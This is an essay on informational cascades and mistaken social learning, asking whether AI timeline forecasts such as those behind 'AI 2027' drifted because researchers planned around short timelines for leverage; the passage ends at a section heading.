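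Cascades may explain some medical fashions. For decades doctors removed millions of children's tonsils, mostly without need and with no controlled studies supporting it. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Unsure doctors may have taken other doctors' habits as a sign that the operation worked, though this example can't rule out other causes.

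Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from an urn, then guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using, having heard the earlier guesses. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses leaned far enough one way to justify ignoring one's own ball.

But identical choices don't prove that a cascade is under way. People may all choose the same thing and still be ready to break away if they see something striking enough. Kariv (2004) had to measure participants' beliefs as well as their choices to tell these cases apart in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*. An outsider looking at a field full of people working on early automation has the same difficulty.

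A cascade of careful reasoners could explain why most of a field works on one scenario, but not why the field becomes convinced that the scenario is true. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) proves that someone who starts at even odds and reasons correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. The people in the queue above should know that their agreement means little and stay about 71% sure. For a group to become confident without good evidence, its members have to make a mistake.

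### Counting the same evidence many times

Eyster and Rabin studied a mistake that seems easy to make. People take each earlier choice as a sign of what that person privately knew, and forget that the person was also watching the people before them. If a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant, someone making this mistake counts a hundred favourable reports, but a careful observer counts only two, because everyone after the second diner was copying.

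The mistake compounds if people can see one another's exact credences. Suppose everyone starts at even odds, and one person has a hint worth 2 to 1, which raises her credence to 67%. Nobody else has any information. The second person sees her 67% and adopts it. The third sees two people at 67%, treats them as independent, and multiplies 2 by 2 to get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The fourth multiplies 2, 2 and 4 and reaches 94%. The fifth multiplies 2, 2, 4 and 16 and reaches 99.6%, having counted the same hint eight times.

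People usually have some information of their own, but it may come too late. Eyster and Rabin simulated groups in which each person received a private signal that could be very strong and saw all the earlier beliefs. Careful reasoners would always reach the truth eventually. People who made the mistake became completely confident in the wrong answer about 11% of the time, because they counted the earliest signals so many times that later ones couldn't outweigh them.

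Avoiding the mistake completely takes a lot of thought. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe the information in group behaviour as massively redundant. They doubt that people fully allow for this redundancy when they see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

The laboratory evidence is less clear, and some of it suggests that the newcomer might learn too little from her colleagues. Eyster and Rabin report that Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 sets of experimental data and found that people follow others much less than they should. They reply that someone can give others too little weight overall and still give the earliest far too much compared with the rest. They also cite a study in which this mistake was the most common type of behavior in the study's model. But most of the experiments weren't designed to separate the two errors. Urn experiments also don't show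 how much AI researchers copy one another. Surveys of whom they defer to on timelines are better evidence of that.

### From 30% to 77%

The diners and the people in the urn experiment all wanted the same thing, so their choices were some evidence of what they knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that this may not hold when people value an option differently. Newcomers may then copy a choice that doesn't suit them because they don't know what the people before them wanted from it.

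Our newcomer starts with a credence of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, that automation will come early. She sees three colleagues working on early automation and counts each as 2-to-1 evidence for it. Multiplying the odds by 2 three times gives 24 to 7, which is 77%. If all three would have taken the job for its leverage alone, whatever they had learned about the date, their choices are no evidence and her credence should still be 30%.

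To tell which figure is right, the newcomer has to ask what would have made her colleagues choose differently. Suppose each of them also started at 30% and then got a private hint that either doubled or halved the odds. A favourable hint would have raised a colleague's estimate to 46%, and an unfavourable one would have lowered it to 18%. What the newcomer can learn from each colleague's choice then depends on that colleague's leverage.

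| Colleague's leverage | Credence she needs to take the early job | Her choice at 46% | Her choice at 18% | What her taking the early job is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Other work | Other work | It wouldn't happen on these hints |
| 3 | 25% | Early job | Other work | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 17% | Early job | Early job | Nothing |

So the newcomer's 77% is sometimes right. If her colleagues have a leverage of three and chose their jobs independently, each choice reveals a favourable hint, and she is right to multiply. If they have a leverage of five, she should stay at 30%, even though the office looks the same.

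But her colleagues probably didn't choose independently. Suppose they joined one after another, each with a leverage of three and able to see who was already there. The first joined because of a favourable hint. The second saw this and moved to 46%. An unfavourable hint of his own would only have brought him back to 30%, still above his threshold, so he would have joined either way. So would the third. The newcomer has therefore learned of only one hint, and her estimate should be 46%.

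Leverage makes this kind of cascade lopsided. Once the people who have taken the early job outnumber those who have refused it by one, everyone after them takes it, but refusals must lead by two before everyone after them refuses. The chance that later arrivals all end up preparing for early automation is 86% if it is going to happen and still 43% if it isn't. They may all be right to prepare, because doing so only requires a 25% credence in early automation, but it is a mistake to treat the number of people preparing as a forecast.

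The error can also come back to the people who started it. Suppose the newcomer tells our researcher over lunch that she thinks early automation is very likely. Our researcher, still at 30%, counts this opinion as 2-to-1 evidence because her new colleague has been reading about AI for years, and raises her own estimate to 46%. She has updated partly on her own choice of job, and neither of them has learned anything about AI. This kind of drift doesn't depend on psychological pressure, and it would happen even to someone who never found a claim more believable for hearing it repeated.

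### When everyone misjudges everyone else a little

The newcomer was badly wrong about her colleagues' motives, but a much smaller mistake can mislead a whole group if everyone makes it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) proved this in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*. In their model, each person starts with one private signal about the state of the world, then repeatedly meets others at random and sees what they do. People's actions depend on their beliefs and on their tastes or attitudes to risk. If everyone knows how common each taste is, they all eventually learn the truth. But a tiny error about how common the tastes are can leave everyone certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is.

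A simple example shows how this might happen with leverage. Suppose 35% of a large field works on early automation purely for its leverage. The others choose according to how likely they think early automation is, so when everyone's credence is 30%, 30% of the others work on it too. In total, 54.5% of the field works on it. But everyone believes that only 30% of the field is there for the leverage, so they expected a total of 51%. They conclude that other people must know something, and they raise their credence to 35%, which would explain the total they see.

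More people now take up the work, and the total rises to about 58%, but people had expected 54.5%. So they raise their credence again. It reaches 67% after ten rounds and 92% after thirty, and it keeps rising towards 100%, though nobody has learned anything and they misjudged one another's motives by only five percentage points. If they had overestimated the share who took up the work for its leverage, their credence would have fallen instead.

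Nobody is likely to notice the error, because as people grow more confident, what they see gets closer to what they expect. Once everyone is certain, everyone works on early automation, as they would expect.

Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. Over time, people rely less on their original private evidence and more on what others do, but what others do depends on the truth only through their beliefs. Small errors can end in certainty, but more generally they limit the group to a few possible answers, so its beliefs follow the truth roughly and in jumps.

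*Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts this result with work by Bohren and Hauser, who found that groups still learn the truth when their errors are small. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption in Bohren and Hauser's framework that rules out decoupling. They also accept that their own result weakens if people keep receiving private evidence. A small error about motives then does little harm if that evidence is strong, but the group can still end up far from the truth if the evidence is weak.

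People who forecast AI now get plenty of news that doesn't depend on one another's plans. A benchmark score or a METR report would be the same however many safety researchers were preparing for 2028. So I expect this mechanism to have little effect on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, at least in a year like 2026. It could matter much more for questions where hard evidence is rare, such as whether governments will respond well once AI can do its own research.

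### What stops the process

Even weak new evidence can break a cascade, because the cascade itself rests on little evidence. In the queue described earlier, one public report slightly weaker than a single person's private hint is enough to make people start using their own hints again, even after a million have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a group of a thousand people whose hints are right three-quarters of the time settles on the right answer 81% of the time with no public reports, and 98% of the time with an average of ten. A well-informed person who arrives late can also break a cascade, since she has more reason to trust what she knows.

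Evidence helps less if people have already made the counting mistake. Eyster and Rabin describe three people who take turns acting and each receive new private evidence forever. Any of them could find the truth by ignoring the other two. But if they watch one another and forget that the others are watching too, all three can become certain of something false.

Members can help prevent this mistake by stating their reasons. If the three colleagues tell the newcomer "I give it 30%, and I'm here because my work would count for five times as much", she has no reason to change her forecast. If they say that they all read the same report, she can count it once. Even the people in Eyster and Rabin's model don't treat others' choices as new information when they know those choices came from public evidence. It also helps if people say how much of their forecast comes from deferring to someone else.

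But people who share their reasons also share their ways of reading evidence, and those can be wrong. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who exchange both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. In the paper's running example, people are deciding whether a vaccine works. Some expect a working vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, so they see one that protects well but not perfectly as a failure. If these people are influential enough, everybody adopts their standard and agrees that the vaccine doesn't work, even if the group would have reached the opposite conclusion by sharing only beliefs.

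The same could happen with early automation. Suppose the best-known people in a field say that if automation is coming before 2029, AI will be writing most of the leading companies' code by 2026. When that happens, everyone takes it as strong evidence for the early date. But it might be nearly as likely if automation arrives in 2035. If nobody has asked what 2026 would look like in that case, the whole field will overreact together.

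Sharing interpretations can also correct a group's mistake, if the influential people are the ones who read the evidence accurately. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides assume that people revise their interpretations only by talking, never by checking the data, so bad interpretations probably last longer under this assumption than they would in real life. Still, the newcomer should ask her colleagues both why they believe what they do and what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

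Disagreement helps because it shows that not everyone has been copying. Someone who breaks with a long run of identical choices probably has strong evidence of her own, and those after her can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that groups may benefit from forming their views separately and comparing them later, so that people can learn from several cascades instead of one. They also suggest withholding the first doctor's opinion from a doctor asked for a second.

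Groups can also learn better when their members slightly underrate how much the others know, according to *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023). People then act on their own information more often, which reveals it to the others. If they underrate one another too much, or overrate one another at all, the group does worse.

All of this requires visible disagreement, which leverage tends to hide. Three colleagues with credences of 26%, 50% and 90% would all take the early job if their leverage was three. They disagree about as much as any three people in the field, but a newcomer who watches them work will think they agree.

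## Have beliefs about AI timelines drifted in this way?

AI forecasters influence one another, and some have admitted it. But nobody has shown that planning for short timelines because work would have more leverage if they were true has made anyone believe in them. The two forecasters with the fullest public records moved their forecasts later during 2025, when they were best known for a story set in 2027. They moved them earlier again in 2026, as AI progress sped up. These changes look more like responses to evidence than drift, though the forecasters can't fully explain some of them.

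### Who defers to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who state AI timelines have worked them out for themselves. The rest may be treating one another's forecasts as independent when they all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that this would make people too confident, and that those who talk to each other most would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

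One person who replied to Clarke thought it was easy to defer without noticing. Someone hears various technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away and thinks the reasons persuaded her, when really she trusts the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Clarke answered that he had done something like this many times himself.

Clarke then ran a survey, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents, users of LessWrong and a related forum, most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, followed by many people who were named less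 often.

This partly supports Clarke's suspicion. A few names dominate, and he grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions. But he also found more variety than he expected, and more people who said they relied on their own judgment.

Some of those people may have overstated how independent their views were. One respondent later wrote that they had probably been too eager to claim a view of their own, when many of their intuitions came from picking up the beliefs of a group they spent time with. The sample may also be skewed, because anyone could answer and people with their own views may have been keener to do so. Respondents also didn't have to say how much weight they gave to each name.

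The survey also didn't ask for dates, so it can't show that deference made anyone's timelines shorter. The same respondent remembered Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five to seven years. People who deferred to Cotra in 2022 may have ended up expecting AI later than they would have on their own.

The clearest individual case is still Eli Lifland, who moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He attributed the change at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. His group had started drafting what became *AI 2027* that January, so he was also helping to write a story about AI arriving early. The drift hypothesis predicts that writing such a story among people who expected early arrival would shorten his timeline, but a simpler explanation is that those people had some good arguments.

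### Two forecasters since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below is calculated from the group's statement that its medians moved earlier by about a year and a half that spring.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
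|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
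| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The milestone isn't the same in every row. Lifland worked out Kokotajlo's first two figures from the chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. Lifland's own 2060 figure was for "transformative AI". A difference of a few years between two early rows may therefore mean very little.

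Between 2018 and November 2020, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI moved about forty years closer. That November, he asked on LessWrong whether he should be more inclined to act as if timelines were short. As far as the record shows, his biggest changes came before he was planning around short timelines on the grounds that he could have more influence if they were true. In January 2026, after five more years of thinking and writing about early arrival, his median was within a year of its November 2020 date.

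That counts against a large, steady drift, but less strongly than it seems. Suppose someone in 2020 thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in each year if it hasn't already, and her median is ten years away. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2025, her median should again be ten years away, in 2035. Kokotajlo's was five years away, so something other than the passing of time had made him expect AI sooner. The progress from GPT-3 to the models of 2025 could easily account for this, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it did.

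Lifland brought his median forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. He attributes ten of those years to badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and another four mostly to his group's forecasting model and higher-than-expected scores on a test of AI research skills. He can't fully explain the other 15, which came in two changes. He thinks the larger one, from 2050 to 2038, was probably a response to fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps to thinking more about an update by Cotra. The smaller one was the three-year move in mid-2024.

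So he attributes about a tenth of the total to a change that was partly social, and he may have forgotten other influences. The gap between the two men's timelines shrank from eleven years in January 2024 to three in April 2025, while they were working on *AI 2027*. Nearly all of the narrowing came from Lifland moving towards Kokotajlo. This fits Clarke's worry about people who talk to each other a lot, though the two were also looking at the same evidence.

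Both forecasts then changed direction and moved later. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. They moved later even though *AI 2027* had just made both men famous for an early date and they had every opportunity to persuade themselves of it.

Lifland changed his forecast after correcting his group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed it again after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that the argument persuaded him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

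In August he pointed to a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who gives his own reasons in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had thought that AI might by then succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take people eight hours. Instead, the length of task that AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days in 2024 but without the large jump Greenblatt had thought possible.

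Kokotajlo therefore came to expect AI later partly because of people he respected. He was influenced in the same way in August 2026, when he had to estimate how quickly AI's speed-up of programmers was growing. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested that the speed-up was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used a slower rate of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Social influence can evidently lead forecasters to expect AI later as well as sooner.

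If habit were pulling the AI Futures Project's forecasters towards early dates, it would most likely show in the judgments they add to their model. The group acknowledged in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that its final views rested partly on modelling and partly on intuition. In April 2025, two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for AI that codes better than any human, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he thought the model might be badly designed or missing something. In January 2026, his date for the automation of coding was a year and a half later than the model's. His date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

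A forecaster who had drifted towards short timelines would probably make most of these adjustments in the same direction, and he didn't. But the model's inputs are also partly guesses. In August 2026 the three forecasters said they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when choosing the inputs. They tried not to look at the model's results first, though Lifland saw results from a simplified model before settling some of his inputs.

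### How *AI 2027* has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Taken together, the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in theory but often fail in practice.

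Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose more slowly than in the scenario, which had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, more than the predicted $18 billion.

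In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. Without the allowance for slower growth, that would move the period to roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

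The scenario was faster than its authors' forecasts, so the 65% may not be a sign of drift, even though they had lived with the scenario for a year and it predicted faster progress than they got. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of them, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly, as they did in 2025.

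Kokotajlo's case also shows that someone can keep using a premise while his belief moves away from it. He kept working on a story set in 2027 after his median estimate was no longer 2027, and the estimate then moved even further from that year.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group, graded a separate survey of 2025 predictions with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two. Many respondents may belong to the same community, so a shared bias is still possible, but the results suggest that the errors didn't come from writing the scenario.

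### Earlier again in 2026

By April 2026 both men were moving back towards early dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave their median forecasts for an "Automated Coder", meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

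Most of their reasons concerned METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. New models had continued a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

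That second change depends more on judgment than the first. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. If the doubling time stays constant, about a third of his 18-month move came from changing the target after a model impressed him. That reaction is reasonable if the model is impressive, but a person's expectations can easily influence how impressed they are.

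The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. This reasoning is sound as long as those researchers aren't repeating what outside forecasters say.

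In August the changes were small. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The group now made clear that its forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, whereas earlier ones had been vague about whether governments might slow it down. That clarification could explain part of any difference from older figures.

The large change came in November, when the group responded to METR's report on Anthropic by forecasting that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Lifland and colleagues call this milestone the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

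Lifland seems to have moved furthest. Three months earlier he had put the easier milestone, automated coding, in 2030. Habit doesn't explain such a sudden change well, because he had been working on early scenarios for years and his habits hadn't changed since August. METR's report was new, and it described a speed-up that was very unlikely under the group's model.

Not everyone thinks the report was strong enough evidence to justify such large changes in people's timelines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who changed their timelines a lot were therefore partly relying on METR's judgment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as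 Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

Staff estimates of their own speed-up are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that AI might have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to explain METR's findings, and noted that staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times. She hadn't seen the redacted evidence either, but thought the report was the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

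Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he largely agreed with METR at first, then changed his mind. On his assumptions, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best AI, and he doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, and that this explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. He also points out that the report concerns AI research, so it can't show how soon AI will match experts in every other field.

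Naam (2026) presents contrary data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's tests with figures on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters revise their timelines a lot on news of fast progress and hardly at all on news like Naam's, something other than evidence is influencing them. The AI Futures Project has some defence against this charge, because in 2025 it moved its forecasts to later dates on evidence that was, if anything, weaker. Many of the people who reacted to METR's report have no record of making a similar revision.

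Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have changed their timelines months earlier. He asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. If he is right, forecasters had been resisting the claims they heard most often, which is nearly the opposite of drift. But he also worried that some were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

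In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved strongly towards shorter timelines. He was writing for Forethought, which had published the case against giving short timelines extra weight, so he wasn't an obvious candidate for drift. His agreement with the AI Futures Project shows that METR's report persuaded people with different habits, but it isn't independent evidence about AI, because they were all reading the same report.

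### Who joins the field, and who pays for it

The average belief in a field can change without anyone changing their mind. If 100 people in a field give early automation an average probability of 20%, and 100 newcomers arrive with an average of 50%, the field's average rises to 35%. Lifland allowed for this kind of selection when he discounted the field's short timelines in 2021. One reply to Clarke made a comparison with philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialise in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Studying religion may have persuaded a few of them, but believers are also more likely to take up the subject.

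Selection can't explain why Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their forecasts, because each man's forecasts are compared with his own earlier ones. But it may explain why people study their forecasts. Kokotajlo's record is well documented partly because he became known for expecting AI early and then seemed right about a good deal. Someone who drifted to an early forecast, saw the date pass and left the field wouldn't have a page of dated forecasts for others to examine.

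The need to raise money could also push people towards short timelines. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor argued that people who run AI projects can raise more if they claim that AI is close, because their work then seems more valuable. She gave the example of the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and many people considered it a failure by 2013. She thought most people promoting short timelines were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying.

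Her examples show that bold predictions can attract money, but not that money shortened AI timelines. To show that, she would have needed to compare the forecasts of people whose funding depended on predicting an early date with those of similar people whose funding didn't. One critic replied that most of the people he knew who promoted short timelines worked for nonprofits. This weakens her argument only slightly, because nonprofits need grants too.

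More recently, a commenter on LessWrong complained about those grants. The commenter favours research on making people more intelligent, which would take decades to pay off, and recalled discussing it with more than five funders interested in reducing catastrophic risks. According to the commenter, all of them said the research didn't matter because timelines were short. This is one person's recollection, and the funders might have had other reasons for saying no.

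Even if the account is accurate, we can't tell from it what the funders believed. They might have thought AI would probably arrive before the research could be useful, or they might have thought this unlikely but preferred to fund work for the early scenario because of its leverage. "Timelines are short" could mean either. Applicants may not ask which, and those who need the money have a reason to write as if they expected early arrival. After several rounds of applications, they would have spent far longer arguing for early arrival than the debaters, whose beliefs moved after 15 minutes, spent arguing for their assigned side.

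### Right for the wrong reasons

Taylor wrote that people were being duped. As a sign of this, she cited the 73% of technology executives who expected AGI within ten years. Their belief looks much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did to her in 2019, but they might still have been repeating one another.

A story from the replies to Clarke shows how this can happen. In 2018, the replier met more than a dozen people who said that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. He traced the claim back through a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, but everyone who predicted it had relied on little more than one source, so if Hassabis had been wrong, they would all have been wrong too.

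Scoring the forecasts wouldn't reveal this drift. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose our researcher keeps her credence in automation before 2029 at 30%, while a colleague who started at 30% drifts to 56%. If automation happens by then, our researcher scores 0.49 and her colleague scores 0.19, so the colleague's drift will look like better forecasting. If it doesn't, our researcher scores 0.09 and her colleague scores 0.31.

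Over 100 similar questions where 30% was the right estimate, our researcher's score would average 0.21 and her colleague's 0.28, a noticeable difference. But AI research will be fully automated for the first time only once, so forecasts of that event can't be averaged in this way. Shorter-range forecasts can be checked more often, and most of those that Todd graded predicted slower progress than occurred. Drift is therefore unlikely to have pushed people's forecasts far ahead of the evidence, but it may still have had some effect, because without it the forecasts might have predicted even slower progress.

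### What would tell the explanations apart

Evidence of social influence isn't enough to show that leverage caused drift. When Lifland spent time with people who had shorter timelines, he may have learned their arguments, given reasonable weight to their opinions or got used to hearing early dates. Only the last would be drift. To blame leverage, we would also need to know that those people, or the people who influenced them, talked about early dates because their work would matter more if AI came early. Nothing in his account suggests that. He says that they held shorter timelines, but not that they planned on them.

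Drift is hard to test for in years like 2026, because strong evidence of fast progress should shorten everyone's timelines whatever else is influencing them. Quieter periods are more useful, such as 2025, when the evidence led Kokotajlo and Lifland to expect AI later. If people who were planning on short timelines moved their forecasts less than people who had started with the same forecast but were planning on something else, that would suggest drift. Someone could look for this in old forecasts if enough people had recorded them, along with the milestone they meant, what they were working on and whom they worked with.

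Another comparison could use grant decisions. Suppose a programme for work on short timelines accepts 40 applicants and rejects the next 40, who were almost as good. The two groups should start with similar credences, since luck decides most of the close cases. If the accepted group's credences rise more over the next year, selection can't be the reason. Social influence could be, because the accepted applicants also get new colleagues. To rule that out, the programme would have to place some of them in teams that mostly plan for later dates.

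One of the replies to Clarke proposed a quicker experiment on deference. A researcher would ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's, and then ask again. Under certain assumptions, the right response is to multiply the two sets of odds. A person at 30% who learns that an independent forecaster is at 60% should then move to about 39%, because odds of 3/7 times odds of 3/2 give odds of 9/14. To test for mistaken inferences from plans, the researcher could instead withhold the forecaster's probability and tell people that she works on short timelines, adding for half of them that she chose the work for its leverage. If both halves moved equally far towards early dates, they would be treating her plan as a prediction.

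## What happens when the public hears a scenario as a prediction?

When forecasters publish a detailed story about the future, many people take its date as a prediction and any later date from the same forecasters as a retraction. *AI 2027* is the best-known example. Its authors set it in the year their leader thought most likely and said in a footnote that they expected events to take somewhat longer. The following winter, newspapers reported that they had delayed their forecast for the end of the world.

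The authors' reason for choosing 2027 was not that work would matter more if AI came early. The case therefore shows how others hear a scenario, but not why people plan on one. But someone who talks about an early date because work would matter more in that scenario should expect at least as much confusion, since she may think the date quite unlikely.

### Why the authors chose 2027

When work on the first draft began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. His co-authors mostly expected it later, but he was leading the project, and they thought it better to follow one person's view than to write by committee. When his median moved to 2028, they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and the story was nearly finished.

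A step-by-step story tends to run faster than its author's forecast. One forum commenter compared it to planning a project. If every step goes normally, the job takes four months, but you promise it in six because something usually goes wrong. You can't say in advance what will go wrong, so your step-by-step account still describes a four-month job.

In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland described a similar problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years. The most likely story can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen.

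One co-author said he might also have given some weight to warning people that things could get strange very soon, but he wasn't sure this affected the choice. That is the closest the authors come to a leverage argument. He also said he hadn't explicitly considered which year would attract the most attention.

Some readers still suspected that the date had been chosen for effect. On LessWrong, one asked whether the authors had really expected AI so soon or had wanted a date close enough to frighten people. Another supposed that they gave 2027 about a 10% chance and wrote about it because most people gave it far less. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. But many journalists would soon make him sound far more certain than he was.

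### What readers saw

On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They also call it one of many possible futures, and compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. In the first footnote, they explained that their median estimates were somewhat later than the story's date, which was closer to their mode. Someone who read only the title and opening lines would have learned the year but not that the authors thought AI would probably take longer. They added this caveat to the main text in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

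Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the story in an interview that May. Lifland said the reception was at about the 90th percentile of what the team had expected.

Some coverage kept the authors' uncertainty. Ross Douthat of the New York Times told listeners to his podcast, Interesting Times, that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. But he then welcomed Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse", and that phrase is probably easier to remember than the "may". The scenario has two endings, and humanity survives in one. Lifland said the team wrote two partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But the presenter of a video about the scenario said that it predicts human extinction unless people make different choices.

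### How 2027 became 2034

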